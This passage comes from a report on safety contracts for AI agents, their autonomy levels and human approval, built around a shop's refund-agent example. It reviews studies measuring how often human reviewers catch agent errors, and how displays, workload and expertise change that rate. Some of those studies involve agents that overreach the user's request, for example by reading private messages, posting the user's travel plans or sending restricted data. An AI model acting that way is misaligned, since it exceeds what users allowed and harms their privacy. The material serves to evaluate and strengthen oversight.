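Bensalem and colleagues split the safety contract into three layers, each with an assumption, a guarantee and a probability that the guarantee holds. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

One example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. The operational layer compares current conditions with those the robot is certified for, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer watches the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

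For refunds, the user layer could check that the agent's plan follows the shop's policy. The operational layer could check that the order comes from a covered country and that the payment service is working. The functional layer could check each payment as it goes out.

The operational layer sets the autonomy level and can change it while the agent works. If conditions worsen, this layer lowers the level, removes some permitted actions or brings the agent to a safe stop. The refund agent might normally make 50 payments between checkpoints but have to stop after every payment when the order system is slow to update. A claim of "up to level N" would then set a ceiling, and the actual level would often be lower.

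The probabilities show how the risks of the three layers combine. If p is the probability that a layer's guarantee holds, the probability that all three hold is at least

p(user) + p(operational) + p(functional) − 2.

With 99% for each layer, this gives 97%, whether or not the failures are related. A provider that handles 1,000 refunds a month and could promise only 97% would have to allow for 30 in which at least one guarantee fails. With more data, the provider can calculate the exact figure by multiplying three probabilities: that the user guarantee holds, that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and that the functional guarantee holds when both others do.

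Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter minimum, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. This formula can overstate safety. Suppose all three layers rely on the same model and fail together in 10% of runs, but never separately. The agent is safe in 90% of runs, yet the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, or 100%. The simpler formula gives 70%, which is too low but still correct as a minimum.

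The probabilities are difficult to estimate. A provider has to use records of the agent's runs, in which each step depends on the earlier ones, so standard methods that assume independent samples don't apply. A provider that replaces the model can keep the same contracts but has to estimate the probabilities again.

The framework also covers only single agents. The user layer checks whether a person has authorised the request and doesn't certify messages from other agents. The framework therefore doesn't cover the shop's night refunds, which depend on a message from a second AI model.

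Bensalem and colleagues would like a small breach of an assumption to weaken the guarantee slightly rather than cancel it. That requires measuring the size of the breach, which is straightforward for a robot's speed but not for a plan based on a slight misreading of a refund policy.

### Profiles and scopes of practice

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft circulated for comment, proposes a standard document for describing a bank's agents. A profile's scope for a deployment D has five parts, S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). In order, these are the agent's tier of autonomy, the conditions it is designed for, what it may do, what it must not do, and the controls around it. If the agent operates outside any part of this scope, the safety claim no longer holds.

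One of their examples is a coding agent for a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests, draft code and propose changes, but it may not merge the changes, release software or read passwords. A person must approve every merge, and the system logs everything the agent does. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

A profile also includes "floors", conditions the agent must meet however good its average results are. For example, an agent that investigates possible financial crime fails if it invents a single fact in a draft report.

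The tiers run from T0 to T4 and, unlike the user-role levels, specify what happens when the agent can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or something triggers a warning. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks anything outside the agent's limits, and the system must fall back to a tested safe state.

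The shop's daytime refunds fit T3 because staff see only the flagged ones. The night refunds would be T4 if the shop had tested a safe way to stop. Otherwise they would be "unprofiled", a status for deployments that have no available reliability claim.

Hsu and colleagues attach the profile to the deployment, so the bank issues it. They accept a vendor's test results as evidence, but never as a substitute for the bank's own claim. This reverses the arrangement in which the provider claims safety up to a level and the integrator only checks that it conforms.

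They make an exception for platforms on which a company's teams build many agents. A platform can have its own profile, which sets the highest tier that any agent built on it may reach. Software has to enforce this ceiling. A single agent that exceeds it disproves the claim and voids the profiles of all other agents on the platform. The platform claim is close to "up to level N", but it covers only whether the agents stay within their limits, not whether they do good work.

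However, software can't fully enforce a ceiling of T2. Hsu and colleagues move a T2 agent to T3 if its logs show that people approve its actions by reflex. The platform can make an agent wait for approval, but it can't make the approver think about the action.

For medical AI, Liu and Liu separate permission from evidence. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a scope of practice does for a nurse or doctor. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital can withhold or suspend an action, or require more human involvement.

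*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how to write such a scope of practice. The hospital divides its work into tasks and assigns each a tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the result and how much the task depends on a doctor's judgment. The hospital then specifies who may act on the AI's output and who must review it.

| Task | Tier | What the AI may do | What people must do |
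|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising laboratory results | 1 | Extract and summarise | Check the sources and look for omissions |
| Checking for drug interactions | 2 | Flag concerns and draft options | Verify the patient's history before acting |
| Scheduling routine follow-ups | 3 | Start predefined steps | Set the rules and audit the results |
| Choosing a chemotherapy dose | 0 | Provide information only | Decide, and confirm the decision explicitly |

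A task moves to a more restrictive tier if, for example, the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete. The shop could similarly require approval for any refund whose order record is incomplete.

The phrase "up to" is especially risky with this numbering. Tier 0 contains the tasks that doctors may never delegate, such as chemotherapy dosing, so a provider's claim about "tasks up to tier 3" would seem to include them.

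### One clause in three drafts

The refund agent's provider could put its error limit into a contract with the shop in many ways. The shortest version gives only the level:

> At most 5 in every 1,000 refunds will break the shop's refund policy, in any deployment up to user-role Level 4.

The shop can't reliably tell from this clause whether the provider's guarantee covers the night refunds. The clause would also let the shop raise the approval threshold until staff review almost nothing, or have staff edit the refund amounts, which the provider never tested.

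A second draft adds the domain:

> At user-role Level 4, at most 5 in every 1,000 refunds will break the shop's refund policy. This claim covers refunds of up to $200 on goods sold online in the United States to customers who write in English.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to properly assess its risk without such limits. Tuan and Sanyal describe a case that shows how much a domain can matter. They ran an agent alongside a Vietnamese bank's normal process for screening new customers. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because one of its settings dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, not the vendor, is legally liable for such a miss. Limiting the agent's autonomy would not have revealed that it couldn't handle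 the names.

When the clause states the domain, the shop knows it needs new evidence before it starts selling in Canada. But it still doesn't know whether an AI may approve refunds, or what must happen if nobody answers a request.

The full version can borrow from several proposals. The prohibited actions and the one-month limit follow Hsu and colleagues, and the definition of approval follows Utah's draft. The requirement to name an accountable person comes from *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for security teams that use AI agents. For each workflow, Zeltser has teams record how independently the AI may perform each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible and which events reopen the decision.

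| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most 5 in every 1,000 refunds will break the shop's written refund policy. |
| Level | The agent works at user-role Level 4. The guarantee does not extend to other levels. |
| Version and domain | Version 3.2 of the agent; refunds of up to $200 on goods sold online in the United States to customers who write in English. |
| Permitted actions | Read an order, calculate a refund, pay it to the original card and mark the order as refunded. |
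| Prohibited actions | Pay any other account, change the rule that flags refunds or start another agent. |
| Tools | The order system, in which the agent can change only the refund status, and a payment tool that refuses any amount above $200 or above what the customer paid. |
| Approval | The shop flags every refund above $50. A trained employee compares each flagged refund with its order and approves or rejects it, but cannot edit it. An AI model cannot approve refunds. |
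| Enforcement | The payment tool refuses a flagged refund unless it finds an approval for that order and amount. A request expires unpaid if nobody answers within 24 hours. |
| Log | The shop records every proposal, flag, decision, approver, payment, time and software version, and keeps the records for a year. |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service answers for the agent's refunds. |
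| Breach | If a flagged refund goes out without approval, the shop stops the agent's payments and tells the provider within a day. The guarantee lapses from the time of the breach until the provider confirms that the stop works again. |
| Expiry | After one month, or sooner if the model, tools, domain or approval process changes. |

This version settles the dispute over the night refunds. The agent may pay unflagged refunds at any hour, but flagged ones must wait for an employee in the morning. The shop can check almost every row in its settings or logs. The guarantee still depends on the shop's employee catching bad refunds about as often as the staff in the provider's tests did, which the contract can't ensure.

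If the provider deleted the row about the level, the shop would lose little of what it needs to run the agent safely. The approval and enforcement rows are much more exact than the definition of user-role Level 4, and they should prevail if they conflict with it.

The number still has some uses. It describes the general division of work, in which the agent plans and carries out the refunds and staff deal only with approvals and problems it can't solve. This excludes kinds of involvement that the other rows don't mention, such as a manager sending the agent new instructions halfway through a refund. The number also helps evaluators choose tests, and a shop comparing twenty agents can use it to rule out those designed for a different way of working before reading all twenty tables.

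## Testing whether the human role gives the protection claimed

In the refund contract, the provider promises at most 5 bad refunds in every 1,000 and relies on an employee to help keep that promise. Before making such a claim at user-role Level 4, the provider has to measure how often the agent is wrong, how many of its mistakes reach a person, and how many of those the person stops. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for their levels instead measures how much help an agent needs.

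### Assisted evaluation

Most agent benchmarks count the tasks an agent completes alone. In an assisted evaluation, a user stands by and helps when the agent asks. The user keeps a log or diary of the help. The evaluator sets a threshold, T, for the agent's success rate and then follows three steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at user-role Level 5.
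2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who acts as an approver and can accept or reject its proposals. If it still falls short, the user also gives feedback as a consultant, and so on down the levels.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator reads the log and assigns the level that best matches the help the user gave.

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect. After a success they reduce the user's involvement, and after a failure they increase it.

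The test grades an agent by how much help it needs, regardless of how much freedom its developers give it. Suppose T is 95% and the evaluator gives the refund agent 200 returns. If the agent handles 194 (97%) correctly by itself, it is at user-role Level 5, even though its developers built it to stop and ask before every flagged refund. A weaker model with the same approval point might handle 90% correctly alone and 96% with an approver, which would put it at Level 4.

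It is also unclear how to run the solo round on an agent that asks for approval before acting. If nobody answers its requests, the refund agent never pays the flagged refunds, so it fails. If the evaluator turns off the approval point, the result applies to an agent the provider doesn't sell.

A test of task success may also fail to measure the protection that human approval provides. When an employee rejects a refund of the wrong amount, they do what the safety claim requires, but the task may still count as a failure because the customer hasn't received the right refund.

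A provider can use an assisted evaluation to learn how much help customers must give before an agent becomes useful. The evaluation is weak evidence of how well an ordinary employee would give that help, because the standby user may be a researcher who expects mistakes. Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to keep approvers at Level 4 from "meaningless rubber stamping".

### The approver's error rate

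A provider can instead treat the approver as a component with an error rate. Suppose an agent takes n actions, of which a share p are wrong. A share g of the wrong actions go to a person for approval, and the person rejects a share c of those. The number of wrong actions that go through is

n·p·(1 − g·c).

The agent makes n·p mistakes, of which n·p·g reach the approver, who stops n·p·g·c.

In an example with invented figures, 20 of 1,000 refunds (2%) are wrong. The shop's rule flags 80% of the wrong ones, so 16 of them reach the employee.

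| Arrangement | Wrong refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| The employee rejects 70% of the wrong refunds they see | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| The employee rejects 30% | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| No approval | 0 | 20 |

The decimal figures are averages over many months. The agent works at user-role Level 4 with either employee, but the less careful employee lets through over 70% more wrong refunds.

Even a perfect employee can't stop the 4 wrong refunds that the flagging rule misses. To meet the contract's limit of 5, the employee would have to reject about 94% of the wrong refunds they see. Staff in the provider's earlier tests saw every refund and let 5 wrong ones through. With staff that accurate, 8 would go out under this flagging rule.

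Flagging more refunds can increase the number of wrong refunds paid. If the shop flags every refund and the extra work lowers the employee's catch rate from 70% to 50%, that number rises from 8.8 to 10.

An employee who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the provider also has to count the correct refunds that the employee refuses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. This was largely because they were cautious, and often ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect.

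### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Researchers worried about human supervisors long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Once a machine does the routine work, its supervisor loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied the related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people supervising highly automated systems struggle to understand what the system is doing and to take over. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias", which means relying too much on a system's output and discounting evidence against it.

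Several recent experiments measure how well people check AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the one closest to the shop's approvals. In it, 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Reviewers who saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action stopped 45% of the forbidden actions. Another group, who saw a display that stated the consequence and linked it to the evidence, stopped 76%.

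Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, including all seven that overreached, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set their own rules in advance and blocked about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the agent asked. Yan recruited part of this third group later, without random assignment, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

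Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. Two of the six solutions contained a silent defect, a mistake that the visible checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They could read, test and edit the code, which makes them closer to collaborators, at user-role Level 2, than to approvers. The result shows that people who can take over don't always notice when they should. It doesn't show that collaborators do worse than approvers, because the tasks were different.

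Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who checked a web-browsing agent's finished answers. Their 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the display presented the agent's work. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap.

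The next table puts these rates into the formula, again with 20 wrong refunds of which the shop flags 80%.

| Experiment and condition | Mistakes caught | Wrong refunds paid at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: short prompt | 45% | 12.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: consequence and evidence | 76% | 7.9 |
| Yan: approval of every action | 60% | 10.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: silent defects in code | 39% | 13.7 |
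| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 13.7 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.6 |

None of these rates would meet the contract's limit of 5. Even at 76%, the provider would have to improve the agent until only about 1.3% of its refunds were wrong.

The shop's employee might do worse than the table suggests, because at least a third of the actions or answers that participants judged in the experiments were wrong. If the shop's rule flags 300 correct refunds along with the 16 wrong ones, only about 5% of the refunds the employee sees are wrong, and a long run of correct refunds gives them little reason to check the next one carefully.

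Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six participants saw those 11 defects, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Conditions that change the rate

A provider can't assume the catch rate from its tests will hold in the shop unless the conditions that affect the rate are similar in both.

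The condition with the best evidence is the display reviewers see. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays. Reviewers stopped 45% of forbidden actions with the short prompt, 57% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and 68% when they saw the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence, and raised the rate to 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change from the third display to the fourth runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

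Better displays also slowed reviewers down and led them to refuse more legitimate actions. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth display, compared with 16 seconds with the short prompt, and reviewers refused 14% of legitimate actions instead of 8%. At those rates, if the shop's employee reviewed 300 correct refunds a month, they would refuse about 42 instead of 24.

Many products resemble the weaker end of this comparison. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links frequent, uninformative prompts to users allowing everything. If a provider tests with a detailed display but ships a one-line prompt, it has not measured the rate for its product.

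Reviewers' own opinions are not a reliable measure of how well they catch errors. In a further experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 new participants a display that linked each requirement of a task to evidence. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a change too small to mean much with so few people. Their confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the programming experiment, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

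Expertise in the work itself also seems to matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A refund claim should therefore require staff who know the refund policy, not just staff who have used the agent for a while.

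Reviewer workload is important, but the evidence on it is weak. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks its reviewer to approve five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that asks for five, because the tired reviewer approves a bad action late in the day. But its results come from a model of fatigue, without human subjects. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests did no better than people who saw 18, but a session lasted only about 11 minutes, so the experiment couldn't show what happens after hours of approvals.

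Until someone measures this, a provider can at least limit reviewers' workload to the level it tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer and type of risk. The system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers when the workload exceeds that maximum. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends breaks, shifts and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving. The shop would break that rule if it paid its employee a bonus for clearing the queue quickly.

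The effort of rejecting a suggestion can also matter. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while extracting data from documents. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, according to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the shop's employee can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject, the catch rate may fall.

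Where an approval point falls in a task affects how long it takes to correct a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checking at chosen points along the way, instead of only at the end, cut the time per task by about 14%. The result doesn't show that people noticed more errors.

Finally, people catch some mistakes far more easily than others. Programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. In Yan's group that had to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport unasked, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have been happy with the call, so the catch rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a mistake.

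The refund claim could fix these conditions as follows. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Wording for the refund claim |
|---|---|
| Display | The employee sees the order, the amount paid, the proposed refund, any earlier refunds and the policy rule that applies. |
| Expertise | The employee has passed a test on the refund policy. |
| Workload | No employee reviews more than 30 refunds a day. |
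| Effort | Approving and rejecting each take one click. |
| Incentives | The employee's pay doesn't depend on speed or on the number of approvals. |
| Mistakes covered | Wrong amounts, late returns and second refunds on the same order. |
| Frequency | About 5% of flagged refunds are wrong. |

### Measuring with planted mistakes

The shop can measure its catch rate by adding deliberately wrong refunds to the employee's queue, a kind of test that Hsu and colleagues recommend for banks. The system blocks each planted action whatever the reviewer decides, so a missed one does no harm. Hsu and colleagues would also record whether the display shows what an action will affect, in addition to the response times and rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking. For agents that ask for help only when they are uncertain, they would measure whether the agent asks at the right moment, how soon a person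 is actually in control, and what the agent does until then.

The planted refunds have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they are all for $10,000 on a $20 order, the employee will catch them all, and the shop won't learn whether the employee also catches mistaken refunds on late returns.

The test also needs enough planted mistakes to give a precise estimate of how often the employee catches them. If the employee catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%, which corresponds to between 7.5 and 10.3 wrong refunds paid. These intervals treat every decision as independent. If two employees make all the decisions, the uncertainty about how other employees would perform is greater than the intervals show.

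The employee would have to catch 47 planted mistakes in a row to show with 95% confidence that their catch rate is at least the 94% the contract requires.

To measure g, the share of wrong refunds that the rule flags, someone has to audit the refunds that nobody reviewed, because planted mistakes in the approval queue don't test the rule. In the running example, 4 of these 684 refunds are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong refund more than half the time. The provider would have to audit most of the 684, or test the flagging rule separately on a large set of known mistakes.

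The same method works for the second AI model that approves refunds at night, and is easier to apply because the model can review thousands of test cases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs for planted wrong figures. It caught none when it could look up no sources, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A night approver with a catch rate of 32% would let through about 14 of the 20 wrong refunds. Because the catch rate can depend this much on lookups, a claim that relied on the approver would have to specify the number of lookups as well as the model version.

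Even the perfect score came from only 25 faulty briefs, so the true rate could be as low as 89%. At that rate the shop would still pay nearly 6 wrong refunds in 1,000.

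## Checking which level a deployment has

A provider's test results apply to the shop only if the shop runs the agent at a level the provider tested. To find out the agent's level, the shop can read the code that runs the agent, its documentation and its activity logs. These sources can indicate different levels for the same agent.

### Reading the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to grade an agent's autonomy without running it. An assessor reads the orchestration code, which passes inputs and outputs between the models, their tools and the user. This costs less than testing the agent in operation, and the agent can't do harm during the assessment.

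The assessor grades five attributes. Actions and environment make up the agent's impact, and the other three make up oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
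| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of steps | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Impact is close to what earlier sections called agency, so only part of this assessment concerns autonomy.

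Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents. Much of the grading depends on a few settings. One of these is `human_input_mode`, which the developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never" for each agent. Seven of the ten received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, and eight received it for actions.

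A setting can be misleading on its own. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay even if no one answers. The shop should check its own code for the same behavior. If a request for approval expires after an hour and the refund then goes out, the request only delays the refund and doesn't make it depend on approval.

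Applications with several agents are harder to grade because one agent may talk to the user while others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues describe two such applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't. Under their rules, a mixture belongs in the middle category, but they placed Dream Team in the highest category for autonomy and GraphRAG in the lowest.

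Three researchers scored the applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa (κ), a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors classify 100 deployments, and each puts 70 at Level 4 and 30 at Level 5. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Fleiss' kappa, the version Cihon and colleagues used, works for more than two assessors.

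Their overall kappa was 0.64, which they call substantial agreement. It was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), followed by environment (0.60), observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Actions were difficult to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten applications, but the raters agreed fairly well on human involvement, which is encouraging for the shop because that attribute is the closest to a user-role Level.

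The grades still don't translate into user-role Levels. They record when an agent consults someone, but not whether that person edits its work, comments on its plan or only approves an action. Inspecting code this way can therefore help identify an agent that never consults anyone, but it is less useful for telling Levels 2, 3 and 4 apart. It also puts a tool that reads orders in the same category as one that pays refunds, since both are preset tools.

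Other facts aren't in the code. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses behaviour that emerges only in use, the agent's adjustments to what users tell it, and the competence of the people in the loop. They also wonder how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. In the shop's case, the code shows which refunds the rule flags and where the requests go at night, but not whether the employee opens the order before approving.

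### Reading the documents

The buyer of a closed product may have only its documentation to assess. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* placed 30 widely used products on the user-role scale using manuals, websites, demos and other public sources. The researchers opened accounts where they could but ran no experiments, and they read documentation instead of code even for open-source agents.

Most of the products cover several levels.

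| Product | User-role Levels | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | It asks for approval of sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | Planning mode is like a simple chatbot; with automatic approval it takes many steps alone |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser agent | 4 to 5 | It carries on by itself once it has a request |
| Enterprise platforms, during design | 1 to 2 | A person configures the agent, often with AI assistance |
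| Enterprise platforms, once deployed | 3 to 5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent |

These ratings describe the products as of 31 December 2025. For platforms, they describe what the product allows, because the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could readily build. Two shops could run agents at Levels 3 and 5 on the same platform, so each would have to classify its own configuration. The relevant level is the one after deployment, when the agent deals with the shop's customers.

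HubSpot Breeze, a platform for building business agents, shows a problem with relying on documents. The Index rates it Level 1 to 3 during design and Level 5 once deployed with automatic triggers. By default, a Breeze agent needs approval for its actions, but one that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. The Index's researchers found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent, although Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at Level 5. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the scale and the Index.

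The researchers recorded only what they could find, so Breeze may have an off switch that its public documents don't mention. Their instructions described Level 5 as having no means for user involvement, so a missing switch didn't affect the rating. Three other autonomous products, from Alibaba, IBM and n8n, also had no documented stop option. A shop that read "Level 5" in the Index and assumed it could stop the agent would be relying on an unconfirmed control.

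The Index also shows how easily an agent's level can change when assessors translate between scales. To qualify for the Index, an agent had to do most tasks independently while relying on its principal for critical decisions. That wording comes from level A.3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and the Index equates that level with Level 2 of the user-role scale. But an agent that does most of the work and consults its user fits Level 3 at least as well, and one that only asks its user to approve critical decisions fits Level 4.

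Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields, under 3%, and resolved them through discussion. This low rate is weak evidence that assessors agree about autonomy, because the fields also cover simple facts such as price and developer name, and the Index doesn't report how many of the 37 concerned autonomy. Reviewers who can see an existing answer may also accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

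Documents may contain even less information about safety than about autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index's project summary, *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy. A buyer could therefore determine a product's autonomy level and still find no safety claim to compare it with.

### Reading the logs

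An assessor can use logs to see how people use an agent, which can vary even when the settings are identical. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They all used GitHub Copilot in agent mode with the same AI model, so an assessor who looked only at the software would have assigned every session the same level.

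The sessions differed widely. People with more expertise in data science more often broke the problem into parts, directed the agent and examined its work critically, while novices more often left important decisions to the agent. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained. A manager's description of how staff use the refund agent is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what they did.

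For refunds, the most useful record links each payment to the approval that allowed it. A program can then search the whole log for flagged refunds paid without approval and for approvals that don't match the settings. For example, the shop may believe that an employee handles every flagged refund between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., but find 15 that the second AI model approved at lunchtime because the system forwards any request that waits more than 20 minutes.

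This works only if the log identifies the approver. If the second model uses the employee's account, its approvals will look like the employee's. The shop should give the model its own account and prevent it from using anyone else's.

The log may also be incomplete, so the shop can compare it with the payment company's statement, which comes from a separate system. If the log contains 1,000 refunds and the statement contains 1,003, three refunds are missing from the log and may also have bypassed the approval point.

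Even a complete log of approvals leaves out much that an assessor might want to know. Ma and colleagues used screen recordings and asked participants to think aloud, which let the researchers see whether participants examined the agent's work or only skimmed it. The shop would have to plant mistakes in the agent's work to learn how carefully its employee checks it.

### How well assessors agree

No study appears to have measured how often independent assessors agree when placing the same running business agents on the user-role scale. Researchers have compared ratings of the source code that Cihon and colleagues graded, of survey answers, and of kinds of work.

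The best agreement comes from *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and didn't want AI in their work. The paper sorts 1,535 answers on a five-level scale adapted from Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study of out-of-the-loop supervisors. At L1 the AI does nothing, at L2 it makes suggestions, and at L3 it may act but a person must approve the result. At L4 it decides and acts unless a person vetoes it, and at L5 it acts with minimal human involvement.

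Three AI models from different companies separately sorted the answers by applying a series of tests in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. For example, an answer was classed as L3 if the developer wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect. Each answer was given the level chosen by the majority of the models. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels.

Two researchers then independently classified the answers of 67 developers. Their agreement with each other, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94. One researcher's agreement with the AI models was 0.95, and the other's was 0.92. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. Raters can therefore score well even if they often differ by one level, but that difference can decide whether a claim that holds only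 up to Level 4 applies.

The result suggests that people can apply precise rules consistently, but Choudhuri and colleagues rated developers' stated preferences, not running systems. The developers often wrote explicitly that they wanted to approve or review the AI's work. Someone assessing a deployment has to find out who approves what before applying any rule, and the code, documents and logs may be inconsistent.

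*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited 52 AI experts to rate work tasks by how much human involvement would be feasible, with at least two experts rating each task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts were predicting how people and AI could share a task, which is probably harder than describing an existing arrangement.

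*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes how researchers developed a small open language model, directing AI agents at every stage. Nine core contributors, who knew the agents they were grading, rated the agents' autonomy from L1 to L5 in 11 kinds of task, using written criteria for each task and level. At L3, the AI manages routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4, it works independently towards objectives that people set.

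They didn't agree unanimously on any of the 11. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Ratings by the nine contributors | Level the team assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | One L4, eight L3 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | Six L4, two L2, one L1 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | Seven L4, one L3, one L1 | L3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | Two L3, five L2, two L1 | L2 |

For data acquisition, the team settled on a level that nobody had chosen. For four of the 11 tasks, the team assigned L3 although most contributors had chosen L4. A claim that held "up to L3" would cover those four tasks under the team's ratings, but not under the ratings most contributors gave.

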